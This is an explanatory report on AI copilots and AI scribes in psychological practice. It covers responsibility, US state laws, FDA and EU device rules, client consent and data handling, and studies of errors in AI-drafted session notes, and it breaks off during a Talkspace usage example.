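# AI copilots for psychologists: how the work and the responsibility are divided

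## What an AI copilot does and what the psychologist keeps

An AI copilot for psychologists is software built into a clinician's workflow that gathers and sorts information about a client, estimates what may happen next and drafts documents. The psychologist checks its output and decides how to use it. A copilot in this sense does not treat the client or make the final decision about care. It is a type of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular person. Medical fields such as radiology adopted such software earlier than psychology did.

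Roca, Zangri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit*, a perspective article in Frontiers in Psychology, distinguish AI copilots from AI that acts as the therapist. In the second model, which they call substitutive AI, a chatbot or self-guided app deals with the user directly and no psychologist takes an active part. They acknowledge that substitutive AI runs at any hour, costs very little for each additional user, and may reach people who would never attend a clinic. They also point out that it is unclear whether the developer, the provider or the user is responsible when something goes wrong, and that some users may come to rely on the program in harmful ways. They favour the copilot model, in which the software supports a psychologist who stays primarily responsible.

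The drawback of that preference is that a copilot helps only people who already have a psychologist. The same article cites a European review that found average treatment gaps of around 45% among adults with major depression, bipolar disorder or psychotic disorders. Software that saves each clinician a few hours a week is unlikely to close a gap of that size. Meanwhile, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, as many as 77% of US psychologists in a survey by the American Psychological Association (APA) reported that their patients use AI, some for companionship and others to try to diagnose themselves. A psychologist with a copilot may therefore be treating someone who also consults a chatbot at home.

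An earlier proposal treated the two models as stages in a single progression. Stanford HAI's *A Blueprint for Using AI in Psychotherapy* (2023) summarises a working paper in which the psychologists Elizabeth Stade, Johannes Eichstaedt and their co-authors borrowed the idea of stages from self-driving cars. In the assistive stage, AI performs simple, concrete tasks for the therapist. In the collaborative stage, it takes the lead in suggesting options, while humans tailor them and make the final decisions. In the fully autonomous stage, it manages the whole interaction with the client. Eichstaedt wanted developers to solve all the problems of one stage before entering the next, and expected this to take decades. Today's copilots span the assistive and collaborative stages, often within one product. The psychologist's job differs a good deal between the two, from correcting a draft letter in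 the first to judging a suggested treatment in the second.

### One client from referral to discharge

This example uses an invented client, a 34-year-old teacher whose family doctor refers her for low mood and poor sleep. A given product may cover only some of the steps.

The copilot takes the doctor's letter and the patient's earlier records and produces a one-page summary with fixed fields: reason for referral, past treatment, medication, known risks and open questions. Information in this form is called structured output, and ideally each entry links to its source. The summary is written by a large language model, which has learned from enormous amounts of text which words tend to follow which. It can therefore write fluent summaries, letters and answers, but it can state false things just as fluently. The psychologist reads the original letter alongside the summary, then decides whether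 to accept the referral and how soon to see the patient.

Before the first appointment, the teacher fills in two short questionnaires on her phone. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression and is scored from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 has seven about anxiety and is scored from 0 to 21. The software adds up her answers, places her PHQ-9 score of 16 in the "moderately severe" band, and highlights her answer to the last question, about thoughts of death or self-harm. None of this requires AI. The psychologist asks her in person what she meant by that answer and judges how much danger she is in. The psychologist also uses the interview to develop the formulation, a working explanation of what started the problem and what keeps it going.

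If the teacher consents, the psychologist may use an AI scribe in the sessions. The scribe transcribes the recorded conversation and drafts the progress note, the entry for that session in the clinical record. The psychologist compares the draft with what she remembers, corrects it and signs it.

Treatment planning uses a different kind of program, called a prediction model. Developers build one by using an algorithm to find statistical patterns that link past clients' records to what happened to them. Given the teacher's scores and history, the model might estimate a 30% chance that she will drop out of therapy early. Researchers can test this figure, unlike a paragraph of prose, by following a hundred clients with the same estimate and counting how many leave early. When a copilot prints "high risk of dropout", the psychologist needs to know whether a tested prediction model produced those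 words or a language model composed them, and whose records the model learned from. In *Inteligencia Artificial aplicada a la psicología*, Roca, Sanchez-Pedreño and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that learned from a private urban hospital's notes and could misread how other people describe distress. With the estimate and its limits in mind, the psychologist and the teacher discuss the options and agree on a treatment.

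During treatment she repeats the questionnaires every week or two. Therapy guided by such repeated measures is called measurement-based care. A progress dashboard plots her scores over time against the course expected for similar clients and shows an alert if she goes off track, meaning that her scores are worse than expected at that point. Some systems can add data from phones and watches on sleep, movement or heart rate. If the alert appears in week six and the psychologist knows that her father died in week five, which the dashboard doesn't show, the psychologist may reasonably leave the plan alone, though in another case the same alert would be a good reason to change it.

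At the end of treatment, the copilot drafts a discharge letter from the whole record, perhaps with an estimate of the risk of relapse. The teacher and her psychologist decide together that treatment can end. The psychologist checks the letter against the record, removes anything the family doctor doesn't need to know, and signs it.

### Psypilot

Roca, Zangri and colleagues illustrate the model with Psypilot, a platform for psychologists and mental health services that covers most of this sequence. It administers established questionnaires, including the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, and its own screening instrument, which covers wellbeing, sleep, health habits, daily functioning and social circumstances. Algorithms use the answers to personalise care, and a dashboard tracks change. Psychologists can also ask a language model questions. Filters restrict it to material relevant to practice, and it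 draws on a database of clinical guidelines and case material so that clinicians can look up the sources behind its answers. The platform presents its output as draft decision support for the clinician to review, and it logs relevant system events so that someone can later trace what happened. The developers host it in the European Union and do not use client information to train the underlying models.

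The log of system events can show that a psychologist opened a draft and confirmed it, but not whether she read it carefully or had time to, so it is only partial evidence of how much control she really has.

The new screening instrument had gone through internal validation but was still under peer review when the Frontiers article appeared in February 2026. The article adds that the integration of the parts into one platform, together with the logic that personalises care, "must be evaluated independently in routine psychological practice settings". Neither of the group's two papers reports results from clients whose psychologists used Psypilot. Good evidence for the PHQ-9 as a measure of depression doesn't show whether clients do better when a platform combines that score with twenty other things and suggests a plan.

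The Spanish article covers much of the same ground for professional readers but is less cautious. In it, Roca and colleagues call the screening psychometrically validated without mentioning the pending review, and write that the design ensures suggestions in line with scientific evidence and the client's real history. The English version is the safer guide because it claims only that the design should make unsupported statements less likely, and it encourages clinicians to verify the references.

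The two papers also differ in what they disclose. In the Frontiers article, the authors declare no commercial or financial relationship that could count as a conflict of interest. In the Spanish paper, submitted the same month, they state that they collaborate with a company that develops technology for psychology and that they did the work with full scientific independence. Neither paper names Psypilot's owner. Both list a Medea Lab in Madrid among the authors' affiliations, and the lead author's contact address in the Spanish paper is at Medea Mind, a Madrid company that sells clinical software to mental health professionals. The company's entry in a start-up directory does not mention Psypilot, so a link between the two is only a plausible inference. The entry includes an unsupported claim that the company's approach doubles clinical effectiveness. The Frontiers article credits all five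 authors with work on software. It seems fair to read both papers as descriptions by people close to the product, useful for learning what it is meant to do but weak as evidence that it works.

### What stays with the psychologist

Roca, Zangri and colleagues base the copilot idea on the distinction between prediction and decision. A prediction is an estimate of how likely an outcome is, given what is known about the client. A decision is a choice of action, and it requires a prediction for each option and a judgement of what the possible outcomes are worth.

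On this account, the software predicts and drafts, while the psychologist decides and takes responsibility. But "responsibility" has at least three senses, and a copilot affects them differently. It can mean doing the task. It can mean having to answer for the work, as a professional does to the client, colleagues and a licensing board. It can also mean legal liability, where a court can order a person or company to pay for harm.

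Suppose the AI scribe's draft leaves out that the teacher has stopped taking her antidepressant, and the psychologist signs the note without noticing. Although the software drafted the note, the psychologist is still professionally responsible for it, because signing it made it her entry in the record. If the teacher is harmed and sues, local law determines who pays damages, and the clinic or the vendor may be sued along with the psychologist. A professional body cannot settle legal liability by declaring that clinicians remain in charge.

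The sources agree on professional accountability. In the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026), a work group of the APA's psychotherapy division holds that final responsibility for clinical decisions stays with the qualified professional, whatever informed the decision. The report carries the caveat that it is neither APA policy nor a practice guideline. In their Spanish paper, Roca and colleagues also place legal responsibility with the professional. They leave more open in their English paper, where they ask what would count as reasonable reliance on an algorithm and how clinicians should document AI's role.

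It is less clear whether the psychologist also has the control that would make this fair. Both Psypilot papers compare a copilot to satellite navigation, which suggests a route. In the Spanish version, the driver holds the wheel, decides whether to follow the route and answers for the journey. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a summary with a missing sentence can still look complete, so the psychologist has no warning like the barrier a driver sees at a closed road. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy makes the same point about verification in general, that an omission is invisible to a clinician who cannot name what is missing. Its work group therefore doubts the usual safeguard of calling the output a "draft", a word that invites light editing. It wants psychologists to analyse AI-generated text critically and, whenever feasible, to reason independently before they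 consult the system. Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when the evidence or one's own reasoning should have led to rejecting it.

The psychologist in the example keeps real control over the discharge decision, which she bases on months of conversation with the teacher. She has less control over the summary of a long record unless she reads the whole record, in which case the summary saves her little time.

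### How many psychologists use AI at work

Psychologists' use of AI has grown quickly, mostly for simpler tasks. The APA's 2025 Practitioner Pulse Survey drew on 1,742 licensed psychologists who were actively treating patients. According to *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI* in Becker's Behavioral Health, 56% of them had used AI tools at work at least once, up from 29% in 2024. Only 29% used them monthly, up from 11%, which suggests that many of those who had tried AI had not made it a habit.

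These figures also don't measure the use of copilots in the full sense. In WBHM's *Psychologists are increasingly using — and worrying about — AI tools, poll finds*, Vaile Wright, who directs the American Psychological Association's office of health care innovation, says the main uses are e-mails, homework assignments, some report writing and scribes. These uses belong to the assistive stage in Stade and Eichstaedt's scheme. The pattern is similar among psychiatrists. The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) found that most do not use AI in their practice, and that note-taking is the most common use among those who do. Such surveys give little idea of how many clinicians let software inform their choice of treatment.

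The benefit that users report is saved time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* (2025), the National Register of Health Service Psychologists' October 2025 survey of 528 psychologists, those who used AI to save administrative time reported saving an average of 3.89 hours a week. This is their own estimate, and it comes from people who chose to use the tools. Roca, Zangri and colleagues attribute a larger effect, a 40 to 60% cut in the time spent on notes, to preliminary industry reports and early studies. That figure should carry little weight for now, because their two papers cite the same article for it under two different titles, only one of which describes a randomised trial.

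The National Register survey also found that 13.3% of active users had entered protected health information (the US legal term for identifiable health data) into AI tools. Whether this breaches confidentiality depends on the tool and the contract covering its use. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy warns that many widely used general-purpose platforms explicitly disclaim compliance with US health privacy law.

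## Legal limits, consent and confidentiality before first use

Before first using a copilot, a psychologist needs a contract that protects health information. She also has to find out whether the law where she practises allows the intended use, whether the product is a medical device, where the client's words will go, and whether the client agrees. Most law written specifically for AI in therapy is American and less than two years old, and it differs sharply from state to state.

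### Whether the use is permitted

The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (House Bill 1806), which Illinois passed in 2025, lets licensed professionals use AI for two kinds of work if they keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use associated with the system". Administrative support covers appointments, billing, insurance claims and messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice. Supplementary support covers other help that involves no therapeutic communication with the client, such as preparing client records, "including therapy notes", analysing anonymised data to track progress, and finding outside resources or referrals.

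The same Act forbids her to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, engage in therapeutic communication with clients, produce treatment plans or recommendations without her review and approval, or detect emotions or mental states. A copilot may therefore propose a plan for the teacher in the earlier example if the psychologist reviews and approves it. The ban on detecting emotions has no such exception, so software that listens to the teacher's voice and reports "elevated distress" appears to be prohibited even if the psychologist checks the result. A suicide-risk model is harder to classify because estimating the chance of an attempt is not clearly the same as detecting a mental state, though one that does so by inferring hopelessness from session notes comes close.

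The Act's wording on progress tracking is also a problem. "Anonymized data" suits a report on a whole clinic, but a dashboard is useful only if the psychologist knows whose scores she is looking at. The list of examples is not exhaustive, so a dashboard may still qualify, and a program that only adds up nine answers probably isn't AI. The state's professional regulator can fine a person or company up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so these limits apparently don't apply to a psychiatrist in the same clinic.

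The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars providers from using AI "in connection with providing professional mental and behavioral health care directly to a patient". It makes an exception for administrative support but has no middle category. The exception includes managing records and "organizing, tracking and managing files or notes" about a session. It is debatable whether organising notes includes writing them, but *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state's social work association, NASW Nevada, lists therapy notes among the permitted uses. The bill gives that reading some support because it requires providers to check independently the accuracy of session information that AI has summarised or generated. The exception does not obviously cover dropout predictions or suggested treatments. Clinicians who break these rules face discipline by their licensing board, while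 AI companies that market a system as a therapist risk a civil penalty of up to $15,000 per violation.

Texas is more permissive, and its rules cover health care generally. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, a practitioner may use AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment if she acts within her licence, breaks no other law, and reviews all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards. She must also tell her patients that she uses AI, which is a weaker requirement than asking for their consent. Because the review duty is a condition of diagnostic use, it may not apply to an AI scribe that only drafts notes. A second Texas law took effect in January 2026. According to AGG's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, it requires providers to disclose AI used in diagnosis or treatment when they first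 provide care, with limited exceptions for emergencies.

Texas also requires providers to keep electronic health records physically in the United States, including records held by a cloud company. A psychologist in Houston would therefore have to keep her patients' records off Psypilot's European servers, even though European hosting may reassure a clinic in Madrid.

Five more states restricted AI in therapy in 2026: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Much of this legislation concerns chatbots that pose as therapists, but some of it applies directly to psychologists. From January 2027, Rhode Island will bar licensed providers from using AI to make independent therapeutic decisions or treatment plans. Vermont's *H.816* (2026) defines "clinical responsibility" as a professional's duty to "review,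 approve, and remain legally accountable for any use of artificial intelligence" in mental health services.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195*, which took effect in August 2026, adopts the Illinois categories and improves some of them. Unlike the Illinois law, it doesn't require anonymised data for progress tracking. It also explicitly permits intake questionnaires, mood ratings, and sleep and activity tracking, and it has no separate ban on detecting emotions. AI may take part in therapeutic communication only while the clinician also takes part in real time, so reading the chat log afterwards isn't enough.

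However, the bill exempts technology that provides "therapeutic session summaries", among other things, if the product does not diagnose or treat and discloses that it is no substitute for clinical care. Read literally, this could exempt some AI scribes from the bill's rules on recording. A cautious psychologist would not rely on this interpretation until a court or licensing board has ruled on it.

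California nearly joined this group. Senate Bill 903 would have required providers to get a patient's permission before using AI to record therapy or triage care, and prohibited AI from making therapeutic decisions without a licensed professional's review. It passed its final votes by 74 to 1 and 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. In the Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026), a technology trade group objected that the bill put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools when every county was short of staff. The objection is persuasive for scoring a questionnaire, where requiring a clinician's signature causes delay without making anyone safer, but much less so for triage, where no one else may notice if a program ranks a suicidal caller too low. Newsom found the bill overly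 broad and invited a narrower one, according to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026).

The governor did sign other bills. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes new duties for licensed providers to retain independent judgement when AI informs care, and for developers and deployers of clinical decision support to reduce bias and document their work. The veto leaves in place California's older penal law, which forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent.

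A copilot with a full set of features could be lawful in Texas, lawful in Illinois only with some of them turned off, and largely unusable in Nevada. A psychologist who works by video generally has to follow the rules of the state where the client is during the session.

### Whether the product is a medical device

State permission does not settle what the product itself is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, but in 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, 2026, is the agency's current, non-binding reading of the exemption. It counts psychologists among the health care professionals for whom exempt software may be intended. The software must meet four conditions:

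- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or sensors, or patterns in such signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

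The last condition matters most for a copilot, because it makes the exemption depend on the clinician's ability to check its output. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a regulatory consultancy's transcript of the document, the agency recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. They should also describe the data well enough for a clinician to judge whether the people in it resemble her own patients. The output should show the relevant facts about the individual patient and flag any that are missing.

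Two of the FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. In one, software ranks chemotherapy drugs by outcomes reported in clinical studies. It is exempt because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, explains the basis of the ranking, and shows which studies best match the patient. In the other, software ranks depression treatments from a similar database. It counts as a device because the developer does not make the full reports available or identify the best-matching studies, even though the use is not urgent and the clinician can see what information the software took from the patient's record. A copilot that only labels a treatment "evidence-based" gives a psychologist less information than the software in the second example.

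None of the FDA's examples is an AI scribe for therapy, so this report applies them to its tools by analogy. A note drafter that only turns conversation into a record has no diagnostic or treatment purpose, so it probably falls outside the definition of a device without having to meet the four conditions. If it adds "consistent with major depressive disorder", it is making a diagnostic recommendation, and to meet the conditions it must let the psychologist see the basis for that recommendation. If it bases the recommendation on the sound of the client's voice, it probably can't meet the conditions at all, since the FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough as a device.

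A questionnaire summary qualifies for exemption most easily. Answers about symptoms are medical information, not sensor signals, and the psychologist can add up the teacher's nine PHQ-9 answers herself. An off-track alert needs more explanation, because she has to know which clients the software used to set the expected course. In a comparable FDA example, an exempt program follows the daily steps of lung patients, shows each patient's figures beside those of similar patients, and warns when days of data are missing. A psychologist's dashboard could lose its exemption if it used continuous data from a watch, because the agency treats repeated sensor readings as a pattern.

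Whether the FDA actively regulates a suicide-risk score depends largely on how far ahead the score predicts. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that estimates future cardiovascular risk from accepted medical information, provided it meets the other conditions. If the same software predicts an event within 24 hours, it is a device on which the agency will focus, because someone making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice, and automation bias grows under pressure. The National Law Review points out that the 2026 revision moved most of the discussion of urgency into the condition on independent review. A score that estimates suicide risk over the next year, with its inputs and testing disclosed, might therefore stay outside active regulation, but an alarm meant to prompt action the same night almost certainly would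 not.

An exemption means that the FDA has not examined the product because it assumes the clinician can examine its advice, so it is not evidence of quality. The agency considers whether the design makes this check possible, not whether busy clinicians carry it out. Software that gives its recommendations to the client instead of the psychologist does not qualify for this exemption.

European law has no such exemption. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is generally a device of class IIa or above, which an outside body must assess, even if a clinician can check every word. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if it needs this outside assessment. The Act also lists uses that are high-risk in their own right, including emergency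 patient triage and the recognition of emotions from biometric data such as the voice. A suicide-risk score or a treatment recommender would usually be high-risk, while a scribe that only transcribes and formats usually would not.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The American state laws only require the psychologist to review the output, whereas the AI Act also requires the provider to build the means of control and the clinic to give her the authority to use them. However, the Act sets no minimum time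 for oversight, and a clinic could satisfy much of the wording with a training course and an override button. EU legislators have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

According to NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribing, a scribe that only transcribes is unlikely to be a medical device, but one that summarises with generative AI probably is. A scribe that American regulators would probably leave alone can therefore be a regulated device in the United Kingdom. A scribe that counts as a device needs at least class I status with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. This offers only modest reassurance, because manufacturers of class I devices declare their own compliance. NHS England also expects a clinical safety assessment and a data protection impact assessment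 before use.

### Where the client's words go

A session transcript exposes a client far more than a note does, because nobody has selected what goes into it. Suppose the teacher spends ten minutes talking about a colleague, whom she names, who drinks at school, and adds that she sometimes wishes her husband would leave. The progress note may need only a line about conflict at work and strain in the marriage. The transcript keeps her remark about her husband word for word, and a lawyer in a custody dispute might one day find it. It also keeps the name of the colleague, who never agreed to be included. An audio file exposes her even more, since her voice can identify her after someone has removed her name.

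US privacy law recognises part of this difference. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, gives extra protection to "psychotherapy notes", in which a mental health professional documents or analyses the conversation in a counselling session and which she keeps separate from the rest of the record. Most disclosures of these notes need the client's specific written authorisation, and the client has no general right to see them. Progress notes belong to the ordinary record, so the client can normally read them and an insurer may see what it needs for payment. Medication, session times, test results and summaries of diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan or progress never count as psychotherapy notes, wherever the psychologist files them.

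A transcript fits neither description well. It documents the conversation, and the psychologist could store it separately, but a vendor's software produced it. The extra protection probably does not apply, and there is no case for it if the scribe files the transcript in the main record. It is safer to treat every transcript as something others may eventually obtain, and to keep as few as possible.

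A psychologist covered by HIPAA needs a business associate agreement before any client information reaches the vendor. This contract requires the vendor to protect the data and report breaches. Consumer chatbot accounts usually come without one. A psychologist who takes only private payment and sends no electronic claims may fall outside HIPAA, but state confidentiality law and professional ethics still apply.

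The psychologist should read the agreement closely for terms on data reuse. A vendor may promise never to train its models on "protected health information" but reserve the right to de-identify the data first. Under HIPAA, information is no longer protected once the vendor has removed a set list of identifiers or an expert has judged the risk of re-identification to be very small. The vendor can then train on it or sell it. De-identification works tolerably for a table of scores but badly for a life story. A 34-year-old teacher who lost her father in the fifth week of therapy and whose colleague drinks at school is recognisable in a small town even without her name. The psychologist should therefore ask whether the vendor creates de-identified data, what it does with them, and whether she can refuse.

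Deleting audio and transcripts soon after the psychologist signs the note limits what a hacker can steal or a court can order her to produce, but it also destroys the only independent record anyone could later use to find an omission, such as the teacher's decision to stop her antidepressant. The best compromise is probably to check the draft against the transcript, then delete the transcript and audio on a short, fixed schedule unless record-keeping law or a pending legal claim requires otherwise. The vendor should confirm that deletion covers backups and copies held by subcontractors, and should state what happens to the data when the contract ends.

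These terms matter even more in Illinois, where the professional keeps full responsibility for "data use" as well as for output. She cannot inspect the vendor's servers, so she controls what happens there mostly through the contract. A solo practitioner offered a standard contract has little power to change it.

### Asking the client

In Illinois, before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, a psychologist must tell the client in writing that she will use it and for what specific purpose, and get the client's written consent, which may be electronic. A general terms-of-use agreement that mentions AI among unrelated matters doesn't count, nor does consent obtained by deception. Colorado has almost the same rule and adds that the client must receive the information in advance. In the EU and the UK, a clinic may have a lawful basis other than consent for processing health data. It must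 still tell clients clearly what it does with their data, and recording a therapy session without the client's agreement would be hard to defend professionally.

A form can satisfy these rules without the client understanding much. An adequate conversation would cover at least the following:

- what the tool does in this client's care, and whether it only drafts notes or also scores, predicts or recommends
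- whether it records sound, makes a transcript or both, and when the recording starts and stops
- who can see the material, including the vendor's staff and subcontractors
- where the vendor stores it, how long each version lasts, and whether anyone will use it for training or research, even without names
- what can go wrong, such as a missing statement or an invented one, and how the psychologist checks for this
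- what will enter the clinical record, and how the client can read it and ask for corrections
- how to refuse, pause the recording or withdraw later, and what withdrawal can no longer undo

The psychologist should also ask what the client has understood, and leave time for an answer. A client in acute distress cannot easily assess a vendor's data retention policy, so it is better to take notes by hand and discuss consent at a calmer appointment. In couple or group therapy, everyone needs to agree because the microphone records everyone.

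Separate permissions are better than a single signature. The teacher may be willing to let software draft her notes but not to let her words train a commercial model, and a combined form would not show this difference. Colorado requires consent to recording only once, unless the purpose or manner of use changes materially. A software update that starts suggesting diagnoses from transcripts would be such a change, so the psychologist has to read the vendor's release notes as well as its contract.

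If a client refuses to be recorded, the psychologist writes the note herself. Colorado forbids providers to deny psychotherapy because a client has refused or withdrawn consent to recording. Illinois has no equivalent provision, but it requires consent to be "freely given" and revocable, which is hard to reconcile with turning away a client who refuses. A clinic therefore needs a routine that works without the AI scribe. If its appointment times assume that software drafts every note, the psychologist has to spend part of her evening writing a note each time a client refuses, which gives her a reason to press clients to agree.

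If a client withdraws consent, the psychologist can stop recording at once and ask the vendor to delete the data it holds, but neither the psychologist nor the vendor can easily remove the client's words from a model already trained on them. Client data should therefore not be used for training unless the client has opted in.

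## Drafting and correcting session notes

Once the client has agreed to recording, an AI scribe can draft a note within minutes of the session ending. The psychologist then has to correct the draft so that the record is accurate, and the time she saves depends largely on how much she has to change.

### From audio to signature

In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues (2026) describe how QUIXXS, a smartphone app they tested at the Charité hospital in Berlin, works. The phone records the clinician and the patient, and speech recognition software transcribes the recording. The app replaces names and other identifying details. A large language model, GPT-4, goes through the transcript in segments of about five minutes, extracts what seems medically relevant and joins the partial summaries. The software then sorts this material into the fields of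 the clinician's chosen template, which include medication, family history and psychopathology (the signs and symptoms of mental disorder).

Other scribes work differently. For example, Talkspace, an American online therapy company, also gives its language model a redacted copy of the client's treatment plan. In every case, the developer's standing instructions to the model, known as the prompt, influence what the note includes and omits.

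An error at one step carries over into the next. If the speech recogniser gets the name of a drug wrong, the model's summary will contain the wrong drug. Replacing names with placeholders protects the client, but if a husband and a brother have the same placeholder, the model could confuse them. A template with a field for every symptom may also lead the model to fill in fields for which it has no evidence.

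The psychologist corrects the draft against her memory of the session and the transcript, if it still exists. Engan, Landstad and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, tested a scribe called Noteless at nine Norwegian rehabilitation centres. Noteless deletes the audio immediately after transcribing it and the transcript within 24 hours, so a psychologist who copies Tuesday's draft into the record and corrects it on Thursday has only her memory to check it against. Later readers will normally see only the version she signs.

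### How a draft goes wrong

Suppose the teacher from the earlier example comes to her seventh session two weeks after her father's death. When the psychologist asks how she is sleeping, she says she lies awake most nights. She stopped taking sertraline, her antidepressant, two weeks ago because she was afraid of feeling nothing at the funeral, and she hasn't told her doctor. Her sister thinks she is drinking too much, but she says it's one glass with dinner. Then she says, "Some nights I think it'd be easier not to wake up. I wouldn't do anything, though. Who'd feed the cat?" and laughs. They talk about the funeral for the rest of the hour.

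The scribe's draft reads: "Client reports low mood and poor sleep following bereavement. She is concerned about her alcohol use. Denies suicidal ideation. Breathing exercises practised in session." It looks like an ordinary progress note, and a tired reader could sign it.

The draft omits the antidepressant. Stopping one abruptly can cause withdrawal symptoms and a relapse, and the psychologist may be the only professional who knows that the client has stopped. Omissions seem to be the most common serious fault in AI drafts. In the Charité study, staff and volunteers acted as patients in six interviews, and raters compared the reports with the recordings on 209 items. The AI reports omitted an average of 33.5 items per interview, while the clinicians' reports omitted 6.3. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six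 scribes for Canadian family doctors, found persistent omissions even though it rated the notes good to excellent. One of the Norwegian clinicians complained that the software filtered out talk about upbringing and conflicts, which may be background in a medical consultation but is often the main subject of a therapy session.

The breathing exercises were invented. They are plausible because many such sessions include them, but the record now lists a treatment the teacher never received. If she is no better in a month, the psychologist or a colleague may conclude that it failed. Another clinician in the Norwegian study found that a draft listed medicines nobody had mentioned. The Charité app stated that a patient took mirtazapine for sleep problems, but the transcript indicated that his doctor had prescribed it for depression and that he had slept better as a result. *The hidden risks of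 AI-generated progress notes in psychotherapy* (Lazarus, 2026), an essay by a psychiatrist, repeats a more alarming story, in which a note recorded childhood sexual abuse the patient had never described. This report is second-hand, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

The draft attributes the sister's worry about the teacher's drinking to the teacher herself. A clinician who reads the note later might think the teacher is ready to cut down, when she doesn't think she has a problem. Mistakes like this are probably more likely when several people talk, as in couple or family therapy. In the Canadian comparison, multiple speakers reduced accuracy.

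"Denies suicidal ideation" is the most dangerous sentence in the draft. The teacher said that she wouldn't act, but she also described a wish not to wake up, which a psychologist would want to ask about again. The draft replaces both statements with a stock phrase that contradicts the second. Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, report a milder case from Dubai. A psychiatrist had asked a simulated patient whether he could hear any voices, and the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist admired the technical phrasing, but the researchers were more cautious because it can imply a more specific assessment than the one that took place.

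Flattening can also leave a note accurate but of little use. Lazarus imagines a man who, after visiting his mother in a nursing home, sits in his car for twenty minutes, unable to start the engine, and wonders when he became the parent. Lazarus suggests that an AI note might reduce this to "situational sadness related to family stressors". That might satisfy an insurer, but it would not help the therapist remember where to begin next week.

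Some errors occur during transcription, before the language model processes the text. The Charité transcripts had an average word error rate of 9.4%, which Gülegen and colleagues consider in line with current standards. Most such errors are harmless, but a few were not. One patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards in a test of concentration, but the transcript included only three of the five letters, which made him look impaired. Another said that her relationship had ended five to six months earlier. The software transcribed "months" as "years", and the report did not connect the break-up to her current depression.

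The AI reports agreed with the recordings on 78% of items and the human reports on 94%. The software did best on plain facts, with a perfect score for family history, and much worse on psychopathology (74%, against 96% for the human reports). The AI reports also included guesses about disturbances of movement, which nobody can see in a transcript. One clinician wrote that a patient had remembered all three words in a memory test, while the AI report correctly recorded that the patient had not. The study covered only six simulated interviews, one of the researchers works for the app's developer, and newer models than GPT-4 may well omit less. The study's main advantage is that the raters checked the reports against what people had actually said.

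A simple way to catch misattributions is to read the draft through with the patient, who knows best. One clinician in the Norwegian study did this, and the patient could then correct the draft or offer another view.

### Smart Notes at Talkspace

The largest of these studies, *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (McCrudden, Swirbul and colleagues, 2026), instead measured how much therapists used Talkspace's Smart Notes. Talkspace launched the tool in April 2024 and opened it to its whole network of therapists that June, for eligible individual sessions. The study covers roughly the first year, in which 162 full-time and 1,366 contract therapists submitted 286,911 notes drafted with the tool. After the full launch, 94% of full-time therapists and 72% of contract therapists used it in an average week. Full-time therapists used it for 72% of their progress notes and contractors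 for 62%, which suggests that they found it convenient.

A therapist requests the draft after the session. If she tries to submit it unchanged, the software requires her to make at least one edit. The company introduced this rule to stop therapists from accepting drafts passively. As McCrudden and colleagues describe it, though, the software only checks whether her version differs from the original, so deleting a comma would apparently be enough.

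On average, the submitted notes were 93% similar to the drafts. Talkspace measured this with the Dice-Sørensen coefficient, which doubles the amount of text two versions share and divides it by their combined length. For example, a 100-word draft of the teacher's note might omit the antidepressant. If the psychologist adds the ten words "Stopped taking sertraline two weeks ago; has not told GP", the two versions share 100 words and have a combined length of 210, so the similarity is 200/210, or about 95%. If she misses the omission and only deletes a comma, the similarity, counted in words, is 100%.

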